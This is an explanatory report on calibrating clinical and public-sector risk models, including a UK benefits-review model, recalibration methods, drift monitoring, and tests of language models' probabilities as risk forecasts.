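*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024), a review of 39 publications, warns of this apparent loss of performance. Some of the methods it covers track changes in a model's inputs or forecasts instead of using outcomes. These methods can show that conditions have changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate.

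The opposite error, in which human review makes a wrong forecast look accurate, is more dangerous. Suppose an intensive care unit's system forecasts a 60% risk of death for each of 200 patients, of whom 80 would die with full treatment. Doctors limit treatment because of the forecast, and 120 die. A calibration plot would show no error because the observed death rate is 60%, even though the system contributed to 40 additional deaths.

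In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), Wouter van Amsterdam and four colleagues show that a model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk after doctors start using it. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not been useful for decisions. If 40% of the patients with a 40% forecast deteriorated before staff saw the forecasts, and 40% still do, the forecasts have not improved outcomes for that group as a whole. Good calibration in live use is therefore weak evidence that a system improves outcomes.

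Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction", from a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, for forecasts that influence what they predict. If developers keep retraining a model that makes such forecasts, its forecasts may eventually match the outcomes they help to cause. Those outcomes may not be the best that people could have had.

To measure calibration properly, the hospital has to decide which risk the system should forecast. For treatment decisions, this is usually the risk without the treatment. A silent trial comes close to measuring that risk because nobody acts on the forecasts, but it stops providing evidence once staff start using the system.

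**Randomised withholding** preserves some of that evidence. The system scores everyone, but staff see the scores of only a random share of patients. The others receive ordinary care, and analysts compare their forecasts with their outcomes. If the hospital hides the scores of half of the 200 patients at highest risk, about 40 of those 100 will deteriorate, and the 95% interval for the deterioration rate will run from 31% to 50%. About 20 of those deteriorations would have been prevented by the treatment. Hiding a tenth of the scores reduces that number to about four, but with only 20 patients the interval would run from 22% to 61%.

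Such a trial is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether showing the scores helps. The hospital can also use it to answer that more important question, by comparing how patients fare in the two groups. Once it is clear that showing the scores helps, hiding them merely to measure calibration is hard to defend.

**Causal estimates of untreated risk** use existing records, so nobody has to go without a score. The analyst cannot simply look at the patients who had no treatment, because doctors tend to treat the sickest. Suppose half of the 200 patients are frail, with an untreated risk of 60%, and the rest have an untreated risk of 20%. Treatment again halves the risk:

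| Group | Treated | Treated and deteriorated | Untreated | Untreated and deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 80 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Others | 20 | 2 | 80 | 16 |

Of the 100 untreated patients, 28 deteriorated, but the whole group's risk without treatment is 40%. The formula for the random audit corrects this if πᵢ is the patient's chance of going untreated. That chance is 0.2 for frail patients and 0.8 for the others, so the estimate is 12 ÷ 0.2 + 16 ÷ 0.8 = 80 deteriorations among 200 patients, or 40%.

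The correction works only if the hospital recorded frailty. Without that record, the analyst would get 28% and have no sign that anything was wrong. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing how much an unrecorded factor could change such results, and using past data to estimate how patients would fare if staff acted on a model's output. They note that developers rarely use these methods.

### Labels that lean towards the score

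When a reviewer has to judge whether an event happened, the score can influence the answer. Suppose the hospital's doctors decide from patients' notes who deteriorated, and some notes are ambiguous. Doctors who have seen a high forecast tend to record a deterioration, and doctors who have seen a low one tend not to:

| Risk forecast | True deteriorations | Recorded deteriorations | Recorded frequency |
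|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 210 | 140 | 2% |
| 10% | 200 | 200 | 10% |
| 30% | 160 | 240 | 30% |
| 60% | 80 | 120 | 60% |

The system now looks perfectly calibrated, although the doctors changed the labels of only 190 patients in 10,000. If developers train the next version on these labels, it will learn the old version's errors.

Blinded labelling keeps forecasts from influencing the labels. People who label cases should not see the score or know whether the system flagged the case, and they should receive flagged and unflagged cases in a mixed order. This usually means paying for a second reading, because the doctor who treats the patient may need the forecast. It is cheaper to have that doctor record a judgment before seeing the score, although a doctor who already knows about an alert isn't blind. A hospital can measure how much the scores influence labels by giving the same files to two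 randomly chosen groups of reviewers and showing the scores to only one group.

Blinded reviewers may still see traces of the system in the record, such as a mention of an alert or extra tests that an alert prompted. Alerts can also affect automatic labels. When Wong and colleagues compared Epic's two sepsis models, their labels depended on which tests and drugs staff had ordered, and staff could see alerts only from the new version. If those alerts prompted some of the orders, they helped create the labels that counted in the new version's favour. This could explain part of the new version's lead, though probably not all of it, since the AUCs were far apart at some sites.

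### The Department for Work and Pensions' live test

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions. That protects claimants from an automatic penalty, but it provides no evidence about the claims the model leaves out.

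DWP began its Targeted Case Reviews in 2022 to find incorrect payments in existing claims. A claimant has two weeks to supply evidence and then has a telephone interview. Before the test, DWP used simple rules to choose most of the claims for review and selected some at random to check for new types of error, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

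DWP also checks a separate random sample every year to estimate benefit fraud and error. It estimated that 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26 was overpaid, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Both random samples should include claims that the new model would not flag. The official documents do not show whether DWP uses either sample to evaluate the model, or whether the live test has its own random sample.

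In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, and how many of those referrals staff had upheld. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave neither figure. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, said it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This wording does not rule out using models to send claims to staff for an ordinary review.

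DWP could learn a lot at little extra cost by running the new model on the claims in its annual random sample, hiding the scores from the staff who check those claims, and counting how many of the errors were in claims below the model's threshold. It would first need one definition of an error, because the annual sample counts any error of 10p or more, while targeted reviews look for larger ones. This difference can make targeting look worse than chance. In 2024–25, staff found errors in 20% of targeted reviews and 24% of the annual sample, yet in its own equality analysis DWP credits targeting with finding about 12 percentage points more error.

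More is public about DWP's older model, which screens requests for advance payments. Staff review a mix of high-risk requests and a random control group, without knowing which are which. This protects well against both partial verification bias and labels biased towards the score. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random sampling.

That ratio does not show how much fraud the model misses. If the control group represents all requests, then

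sensitivity = share of requests flagged × 3

If flagged requests are fraudulent at three times the overall rate, a model that flags 2% of requests would catch 6% of the fraud, while one that flags 20% would catch 60%. DWP does not publicly disclose how many requests the model handles. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told MPs that the department has no formal random programme to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests, and infers it from wider statistics. DWP could estimate this share from the control group if the group is large enough and DWP knows each request's chance of selection.

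The labels are less reliable than the sampling. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refuse the payment. If they refuse a request because an honest claimant could not produce the evidence, the request will appear in the data as fraud. The National Audit Office adds that DWP feeds the outcomes of reviews back into the model, so such mistakes could affect which claimants the model flags next.

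## How are miscalibrated forecasts corrected, and when should they be left alone?

A hospital with trustworthy outcome data can recalibrate its system by adjusting the forecasts without rebuilding the model. An analyst fits a rule that converts each original forecast into a corrected one, and the software applies the rule to every later patient. Fitting the rule takes seconds, but it is harder to tell whether the correction will be right for those later patients.

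### Methods of correction

The simplest correction, an intercept update, moves every forecast by the same amount on the log-odds scale:

logit(new forecast) = logit(old forecast) + a

Here a is the calibration intercept with the slope fixed at 1. Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) estimate it in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* by running the existing model on recent patients with known outcomes. The update corrects forecasts that are too high or too low across the whole range, for example because the event has become rarer for everyone. It works poorly for the invented hospital, where a is about −0.10. The update lowers the expected number of deteriorations there from 700 to the observed 650, but it also lowers the 2% forecast, which was already too low, to 1.8%.

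Logistic recalibration estimates a slope as well, so it can also repair forecasts that are too extreme or too timid:

logit(new forecast) = a + b × logit(old forecast)

Machine learning researchers call this Platt scaling when they apply it to a model's scores. The hospital has already fitted this equation to measure its calibration (before rounding, a is −0.724 and b is 0.7015). To correct a forecast of 60%, the software takes its log-odds, 0.405, multiplies by 0.7015 and subtracts 0.724. The result is −0.440, the log-odds of 39.2%, compared with an observed frequency of 40%.

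Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls all forecasts towards 50%, which helps when a model is overconfident in both directions and the event happens about half the time. It is a poor fit for rare events, because 50% is far above their actual rate. The best-fitting temperature for the hospital is about 1.07, and it raises the expected number of deteriorations to 775, which is further from the actual number than before.

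Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the forecast rises, so it can follow bends in the calibration curve that a slope and intercept would miss. The software sorts the cases by forecast and merges neighbouring levels wherever the higher forecast has the lower observed frequency. Suppose 20 of 80 patients with a 30% forecast deteriorated, and 4 of 20 with a 60% forecast did. The observed frequency falls from 25% to 20% as the forecast rises, so both groups would get a corrected forecast of 24% (24 of 100). In the hospital's full data, the frequencies already rise at every step, so the method replaces each forecast with the observed frequency.

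| Method | Numbers to estimate | 2% becomes | 10% becomes | 30% becomes | 60% becomes | Expected deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 2% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 700 |
| Intercept update | 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 28.0% | 57.7% | 650 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 31.2% | 59.4% | 775 |
| Logistic recalibration | 2 | 3.1% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 39.2% | 650 |
| Isotonic regression | up to 4 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 650 |

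Logistic recalibration keeps the patients in the same order as long as the slope is positive, so the hospital's AUC stays at 0.73, but it can still change decisions. At a treatment threshold of 30%, the uncorrected forecasts have a net benefit of −0.009. After the correction, only the 200 patients with a forecast of 39.2% are above the threshold, and the net benefit is about +0.003. Isotonic regression can change the AUC slightly when it merges levels and creates ties.

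All these corrections use only the old forecast, so surgical and medical patients who share a 10% forecast get the same new number even if their real risks differ. To separate them, developers must refit the model on new data, either by estimating the weight of every predictor again or by adding predictors. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after an intercept update. Their developers had used a younger group, and the link between dementia and predictors such as cholesterol varies with age.

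*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers and found an emerging consensus on how to update regression models. It also found that more guidance is still needed on machine learning models and on models that developers update continually.

### Fitting and testing on different cases

Isotonic regression has no error in the table because it copied the observed frequencies, including whatever part of them was due to chance, so this result is not evidence in its favour. If 11 of the hospital's first 20 patients with a 60% forecast had deteriorated, which could easily happen with a true rate of 40%, the method would have set the new forecast at 55% and again shown no error. The mistake could show up only in patients whose data were not used in the fitting.

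Published studies do not always test a correction on new data. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model* applied a Swedish tool for estimating suicide risk after self-harm to 16,130 people at an English hospital, 106 of whom died by suicide within a year. The observed-to-expected ratio was 0.56 before recalibration and 1.00 after. However, the second figure appears to have been calculated on the same people whose data were used to recalibrate the tool, in which case it had to be close to 1.

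*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of several credit models by 64% to 93%, from between 0.071 and 0.081 to between 0.005 and 0.029. The recalibration used outcomes from the later period that the models were forecasting, which a lender would not have had in time. The paper therefore treats the result as a diagnosis that most of the error lay in the scale of the probabilities, not as a correction anyone could deploy.

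An analyst with plenty of cases can set some aside to test the correction. With fewer, the analyst can divide them into five parts, fit the correction on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. If the system will forecast future cases, the test cases should also come later than the fitting cases. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) compared testing on randomly chosen cases with testing on later ones, using models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. For a logistic regression model, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0051 on randomly chosen cases from the same ten days as the training data and 0.0092 on cases from the first day after the training period.

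### How many new outcomes each method needs

Chance can distort each extra number in a correction. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured this effect in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They used a 2015 survey of American high school students to build a score that estimates, from 14 answers, whether a student reports a suicide attempt in the past year. They applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the forecasts were too high in three of the four. In 2017, students reported about 18% fewer attempts than the score implied.

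Ma and colleagues next updated the score with the answers of 250 to 4,000 students from each later survey, tested it on other students and repeated this 50 times. They counted a result as close if the intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. With 1,000 students, the updates succeeded this often:

| Survey | Was the unchanged score close? | Intercept update | Intercept and slope | Refitted model |
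|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | No | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | No | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | Yes | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | No | 76% | 66% | 70% |

The 2021 row shows that a needless correction can make a score worse. The score already met the standard that year, but it no longer did after the intercept update in 16% of the repetitions and after refitting in 32%.

Refitting on only 250 students was clearly harmful. Those samples averaged 19 to 27 attempts, and the refitted models ranked students worse, lowering AUC by about 0.04. With 2,000 students, the intercept update was close in at least 92% of repetitions. Ma and colleagues call these figures a planning benchmark for this score, not a general minimum. The surveys sampled students in clusters and weighted their answers, so 1,000 students carried about as much information as 400 to 600 chosen independently. A hospital with simpler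 data and an equally common event might need fewer people.

Elayan and colleagues found the same weakness in refitting when they updated a model of five-year survival in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had only 235 recent patients from north-east England. A model built on those patients alone had a calibration slope of 0.29, which means its forecasts were far too extreme. Its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the existing model.

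The existing model's average forecast for the north-east was already right to within 0.04 percentage points, and Elayan and colleagues report that recalibrating it anyway did no harm. Their figures are averages over 200 resampled datasets, in which corrections that go wrong in opposite directions can cancel out, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict the 2021 survey result. Ma and colleagues counted how often a single correction went wrong, which is closer to a hospital's situation because a hospital gets only one correction.

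Small hospitals may never have enough cases to recalibrate a model reliably. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission model at an urban hospital in Tennessee and two smaller ones nearby. Under published sample size rules, the smaller hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 cases to recalibrate, but they had 3,187 and 905. Platt scaling on local data improved their calibration on average, but the results varied more from year to year. Pooling all three hospitals' cases did not help much, because 88% to 97% of them came from the urban hospital and the pooled correction was almost the same as the one based on that hospital alone.

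Brown and colleagues also tried making up for the shortage of patients with synthetic ones from generative models, using intensive care data from hospitals across the United States. They measured how far each corrected model was from an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. For the smallest group of southern hospitals, the best synthetic data reduced this distance from 0.77 to 0.39, but pooling real patients from all the southern hospitals reduced it to 0.16. In the north-east, two groups did better with their own few cases, at about 0.2, than with pooled or synthetic data. Copying existing patients until there were enough made almost no difference, as expected, since copies contain no new information.

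### The dispute over routine recalibration

Swaminathan and colleagues use "reflexive recalibration" for any adjustment that researchers make because forecasts are miscalibrated, without asking why. They think such adjustments are often a mistake, even when the statistics are sound.

In the main example, Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that the model is miscalibrated for its patients, because pathologists at the two hospitals grade tumours differently, and corrects it. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the correction will soon miscalibrate a model that would otherwise be right for its patients. If both grading practices are widespread, other hospitals should choose between the original and corrected models according to how their own pathologists grade. They would not know to do this if the published correction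 were labelled only "for Hospital B".

One model of prostate cancer risk was built on data from a trial that asked every man about family history, while ordinary medical records often mention it only if a relative had aggressive disease. A "yes" in a medical record therefore signals a higher risk than a "yes" in the trial. An intercept update would have hidden this cause of miscalibration, but any hospital can find it by looking at how its staff record family history, even before it has collected any outcomes.

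Swaminathan and colleagues also object that "local" has no clear meaning. Patients in London may differ more from patients in north-east England than from patients in Paris. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and testing a sepsis model separately in each would cost too much. When "local" means an ethnic group, as in several recalibrations of the Framingham heart disease model, changing the intercept amounts to adding race as a predictor without explaining why race should matter.

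The argument for updating a model locally is that new patients in the same setting will get more accurate forecasts. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper on calibration recommends considering an update for this reason, and Swaminathan and colleagues quote it as an example of the advice they oppose. Among recent patients in London, the lung disease model predicted that 75% would survive five years, and 81% did. A doctor using it there would have given patients forecasts that were too pessimistic, whether the cause was better treatment or a change in coding. Estimating one number largely removed the error.

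The cause of miscalibration can also be impossible to establish. Between 2015 and 2023, the student survey changed its season and sampling and switched from paper to tablets, and there was a pandemic. Ma and colleagues could not separate the effects of these changes, yet updating the intercept worked in most repetitions. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that investigators often lack the data for a full explanation, but argue that a partial one is still useful. They do not oppose recalibrating after an investigation.

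The two sides disagree less than the title *Against reflexive recalibration* suggests. A correction helps if the error is real and will last, and knowing the cause mainly helps the hospital judge whether both are true. The hospital should not recalibrate at all if staff prevented deteriorations because of the forecasts, or if reviewers' labels were biased towards the score, because the apparent error then comes partly from how the hospital gathered its evidence.

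A broken data feed is another such cause, and recalibration can hide it. When the Toronto kidney model received images in the wrong format, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Recalibration would have given nearly every infant a forecast close to the base rate. The calibration plot would then have looked fine, and the team might never have found the fault.

A hospital can reasonably correct a large error without knowing its deeper cause, once it has checked its data feed, its labels and any planned changes in practice. Waiting for a complete explanation would leave staff acting on forecasts they know to be wrong.

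### When conditions change after the fitting

Hospital B's problem, a correction that fits past conditions rather than current ones, also arises over much shorter periods. Liu used a log of 40 million advertisements shown over ten days in 2014. People clicked on about 17% of them. A click is not a harmful event, but with this much data, a shortage of cases cannot explain most of the failures.

Liu trained three kinds of model on five days of data and used them to forecast each of the next four days. Before each day, Liu recalibrated the models on the preceding six hours of data, once with Platt scaling and once with isotonic regression. Liu then repeated this with training data that began a day later, making 48 corrections in total. The best correction reduced the expected calibration error by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038, but between 14 and 17 of the 48 increased it, depending on the random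 seed used in training.

In the worst case, Platt scaling doubled the ECE of a logistic regression model, from 0.0054 to 0.0112. During the six evening hours used for fitting, the model's forecasts had been 0.7 percentage points too low on average, so the correction raised them. The next day, the uncorrected forecasts would have been 0.3 points too high. The correction was applied to that whole day, which had a different mix of users from the evening.

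A longer fitting period helped, up to a point. These counts leave out the first forecast day, for which the fitting hours came from the day itself:

| Hours used for fitting | Corrections that increased the ECE (of 36) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15–18 |
| 3 | 16–20 |
| 6 | 13–17 |
| 12 | 3–5 |
| 24 | 9–11 |

Covering more of the day improved the correction more than having more cases did. When Liu used only a random 5% of the cases from the 12-hour period, about as many as in a single hour, the correction kept 88% of the improvement. Liu could not fully explain why 24 hours did worse than 12, and ten days from one company's log is too little evidence to treat 12 hours as a rule.

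Liu also tested whether applying isotonic regression only when the ECE in the fitting period was above a limit could prevent the harm. On the second set of runs, this gave an average ECE of 0.0082, compared with 0.0081 for always applying it and 0.0083 for never applying it. Recent error was too weak a predictor of the next day's error.

One winter month or one ward of unusually sick patients might be a hospital's equivalent of an evening. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends fitting Platt scaling on 6 to 12 months of a hospital's own admissions. If patients vary with the seasons, Liu's results are a reason to use closer to 12 months.

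### Monitoring after a correction

Leaving a model uncorrected can also be harmful, because its forecasts can drift away from actual outcomes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, its average forecast was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average forecast had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Tracking the AUC may not reveal this drift. In American models of kidney injury from the same decade, the AUC stayed around 0.75 while the forecasts became increasingly too high.

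The usual way to watch for drift is to recalculate calibration on a rolling window of recent cases. The intensive care paper recommends checking the slope, intercept and observed-to-expected ratio every quarter, and refitting the Platt scaling when any of them leaves a range set in advance. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* automated the process for covid-19 patients in New York. The software checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the check every 500 patients and updated the model when miscalibration passed a limit. The updated models outperformed the originals throughout the pandemic's waves, as treatment and survival changed quickly.

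When conditions are stable, the same procedure can respond to random variation. Suppose the invented hospital's corrected forecasts are now perfectly calibrated, and it treats 1,000 patients a quarter, of whom about 65 deteriorate. Chance alone gives the quarterly intercept a standard error of about 0.13. If the hospital recalibrates whenever the intercept is more than 0.10 from zero, the limit Ma and colleagues used, it will do so in about 45% of quarters. It will make at least one needless correction in nine years out of ten, and each of these will make the forecasts worse.

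A window of 10,000 patients would reduce false alarms to about 2% of checks, but it would take two and a half years to fill and would be slow to reveal a sudden change. The hospital can instead act only when the error is large enough to change decisions and one of the tests designed for repeated checks shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. An alarm should then start an investigation rather than an automatic correction, which would amount to reflexive recalibration on a schedule.

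Well-designed calibration alarms need not go off often. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed three models of complications after surgery through ten years and almost 1.6 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. Software tracked calibration continuously. When it detected a deterioration, a second test, favouring the smallest adequate change, chose among keeping the model, changing the intercept, changing the intercept and slope, or fitting a more flexible curve. The model for deaths needed two corrections, the one for pneumonia four and the one for readmissions six. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports a similar result for a kidney injury model, which stayed well calibrated over six years with one retraining and two recalibrations.

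The corrections in the surgery study benefited some patients more than others. About 91% of the patients were men, so men's outcomes largely determined each update. For pneumonia, the original model's calibration had worsened for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. The updates improved the forecasts more for men, and in later years the gap was wider than with the uncorrected model. Davis and colleagues had adjusted the models using figures for all patients together, as hospitals normally do, and a gap between men and women cannot be seen in combined figures.

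## Can the probabilities given by language models be trusted as risk forecasts?

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a patient's notes or a claimant's letters directly, so a developer can ask one for a risk forecast without first building a model from past cases. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, some language models' forecasts were close to the observed frequencies, while others were wrong by more than 20 percentage points on average.

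### Four ways to get a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. A developer can ask whether a patient will die in hospital and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token:

risk = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

A language model's probability for an answer measures how strongly the model favours one answer word over the other, given the text so far. *ViSTA* (2026), a study of models that read clinical measurements, points out that nobody has fitted these probabilities to clinical outcomes or to the base rate. A model's preference for one answer can therefore make its probabilities extreme.

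The problem gets worse if the model reasons before it answers. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, about 3,228 intensive care patients. Its probabilities varied from patient to patient when it answered immediately, but when it wrote out its reasoning first, the probability of its chosen answer was never below 0.9998. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, which the answer token then mostly repeated.

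A developer can instead prompt the model to write a percentage. This works even when a vendor hides the token probabilities, and many forecasting tests use this method. But the model generates the percentage the same way it generates any other text, and the number matches a real frequency only if the model's training happened to produce that match.

Another option is to ask the same question several times and count the answers. This measures how stable the answer is. If a patient has a 30% risk of death and the model correctly judges survival more likely each time, every answer will be "survive" and the estimated risk will be 0%. With ten samples per patient, Jang and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.236 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.583 for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Instructing the models to weigh the evidence for both outcomes lowered these only to 0.205 and 0.575.

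Finally, a developer can train a separate model on past cases to predict whether the language model's answer is right or whether the event will happen. Unlike the other methods, this one always requires past cases with known results.

### Confidence in an answer

A model's confidence that its answer is right is different from the probability of an event. If a model's confidence that a patient will stay well is 95%, its estimate of the patient's risk of deterioration is 5%. When there are two possible outcomes, confidence in the more likely one is at least 50%, but most risks of harmful events are far below 50%.

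Mistaking a model's confidence in its answer for its probability that an event will happen can spoil a test. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, to five models. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure of 50% or more for all but one question. If those figures had been probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, since 40% of the events happened. But 65% of its answers were right, so it had evidently given its confidence in whichever answer it chose.

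Nel scored the model's probabilities as chances of "yes" and reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395, the worst of the five models. If the probabilities instead express confidence in the chosen answer, they average 80%, while 65% of the answers were right, so the model was still overconfident, but by about 15 points on average instead of 40.

Claude Opus 4.5's probabilities covered the whole range, so it seems to have followed the instruction. But its forecasts were too extreme. Seven of the 36 events it gave less than a 10% chance happened, and six of the 20 it gave more than a 90% chance did not. Its Brier score was 0.227, barely better than the 0.240 from forecasting the base rate every time.

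A model's reported confidence can still help rank cases. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test on football matches, models picked the right result in 50% of the forecasts where they reported the least confidence and 73% of those where they reported the most. The reported confidence was not a calibrated probability of being right.

### Leaked outcomes

A test on past events is fair only if the model's training data does not include the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) counts a question as open to leakage if it resolves before the model's cutoff date, when its training text ends, because the model may reproduce the reported outcome instead of forecasting it. Suppose a model's Brier score would be 0.20 without leakage, but on one question in five it gives the correct outcome a probability of 1 because that outcome was in its training data. Those questions score 0, so its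 measured score improves to 0.16.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date does not solve this. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably judge whether their own knowledge comes from before or after that date.

Web search is another way for outcomes to leak into a test, even when the developer restricts results by date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search result about the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. The choice of questions can also leak outcomes. If a company shuts down, reporters write less about it afterwards, so a test built from later news will include fewer questions about it than a forecaster would have faced at the time.

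*AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system built from language models and web search, estimates that 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the forecast date, and that removing suspect results changed the Brier score by less than 1%. However, the leak-detection software missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found by hand, so the true effect of leaks on the score may be somewhat larger.

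Live questions avoid all of this because nobody knows the outcomes when the model makes its forecasts. The research group Epoch AI says that training data therefore cannot contaminate ForecastBench, a public benchmark that asks about unresolved events. The drawback is that evaluators have to wait for results. A hospital's silent trial is a live test of the same kind.

### Results on forecasting questions

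Without search, language models have done only a little better than the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events. On the half that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate, an improvement of 11% to 15%. The newer Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

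Li and colleagues say these questions came after the models' training cutoffs, but according to their own list of dates, this is true only of Opus 4.1. The training data of the other three extends later, in one case to January 2026. Opus 4.1 scored best of the four, so recall of outcomes does not seem to have helped the others much.

Systems that search for news do far better. *AIA Forecaster* compares its system with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, on 498 questions from ForecastBench:

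| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.111 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.122 |
| General public (median) | 0.145 |

Chance could explain the small difference between the system and the superforecasters. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from prediction markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. It also made live forecasts for 64 markets, scoring 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. A forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so without search the system was often confidently wrong.

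By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

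*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a live tournament in which people and AI systems answered the same questions. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 tournament, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

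These results may not extend to patients or benefit claims. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with many of its questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August 2026 none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price. A hospital has no market price for a patient's risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but thinks researchers still have to find out how well it does on other kinds.

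Models with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models live on 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

### Results on clinical and other risks

Most studies of clinical language models report how well the models rank patients but give little attention to calibration, according to *CURA* (2026). Two studies from 2026 report both ranking and calibration.

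Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, split the notes from each of 702 hospital stays at a random moment. The models read the earlier notes and estimated the probability of later events, such as dialysis or death. Jang and colleagues gave models intensive care measurements and asked for the probability of death in hospital or of sepsis within six hours. The figures below are for models with no training on the task:

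| Task | Model | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later events in a hospital stay | GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.80 |
| Later events in a hospital stay | gpt-oss-120b | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.70 |
| Death in hospital | GPT-5.1 | 0.103 | 0.085 | 0.84 |
| Death in hospital | gpt-oss-120b | 0.185 | 0.263 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis within six hours | GPT-5.1 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.72 |
| Sepsis within six hours | gpt-oss-120b | 0.187 | 0.321 | 0.64 |

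GPT-5's result on later events is encouraging. Always forecasting the base rate of 25% would have scored 0.200. GPT-5 did 27% better, while gpt-oss-120b barely improved on that score. But the test had only 500 questions, and with that many sorted into ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.04. The questions also came from only about 50 hospital stays, so they contain less information than questions about 500 separate patients would. Another language model wrote the questions and decided from the later notes what had happened, so its mistakes affect every score.

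GPT-5.1 was much less reliable on sepsis. Few of these patients developed sepsis, so the model's average error of 16 points must come mostly from forecasts that were too high. The dataset has been public since 2019, so any leakage into the model's training data would have made it look better than it is. Conventional models built for this kind of data reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on the two tasks. Neither study compared the language models' forecasts with doctors'.

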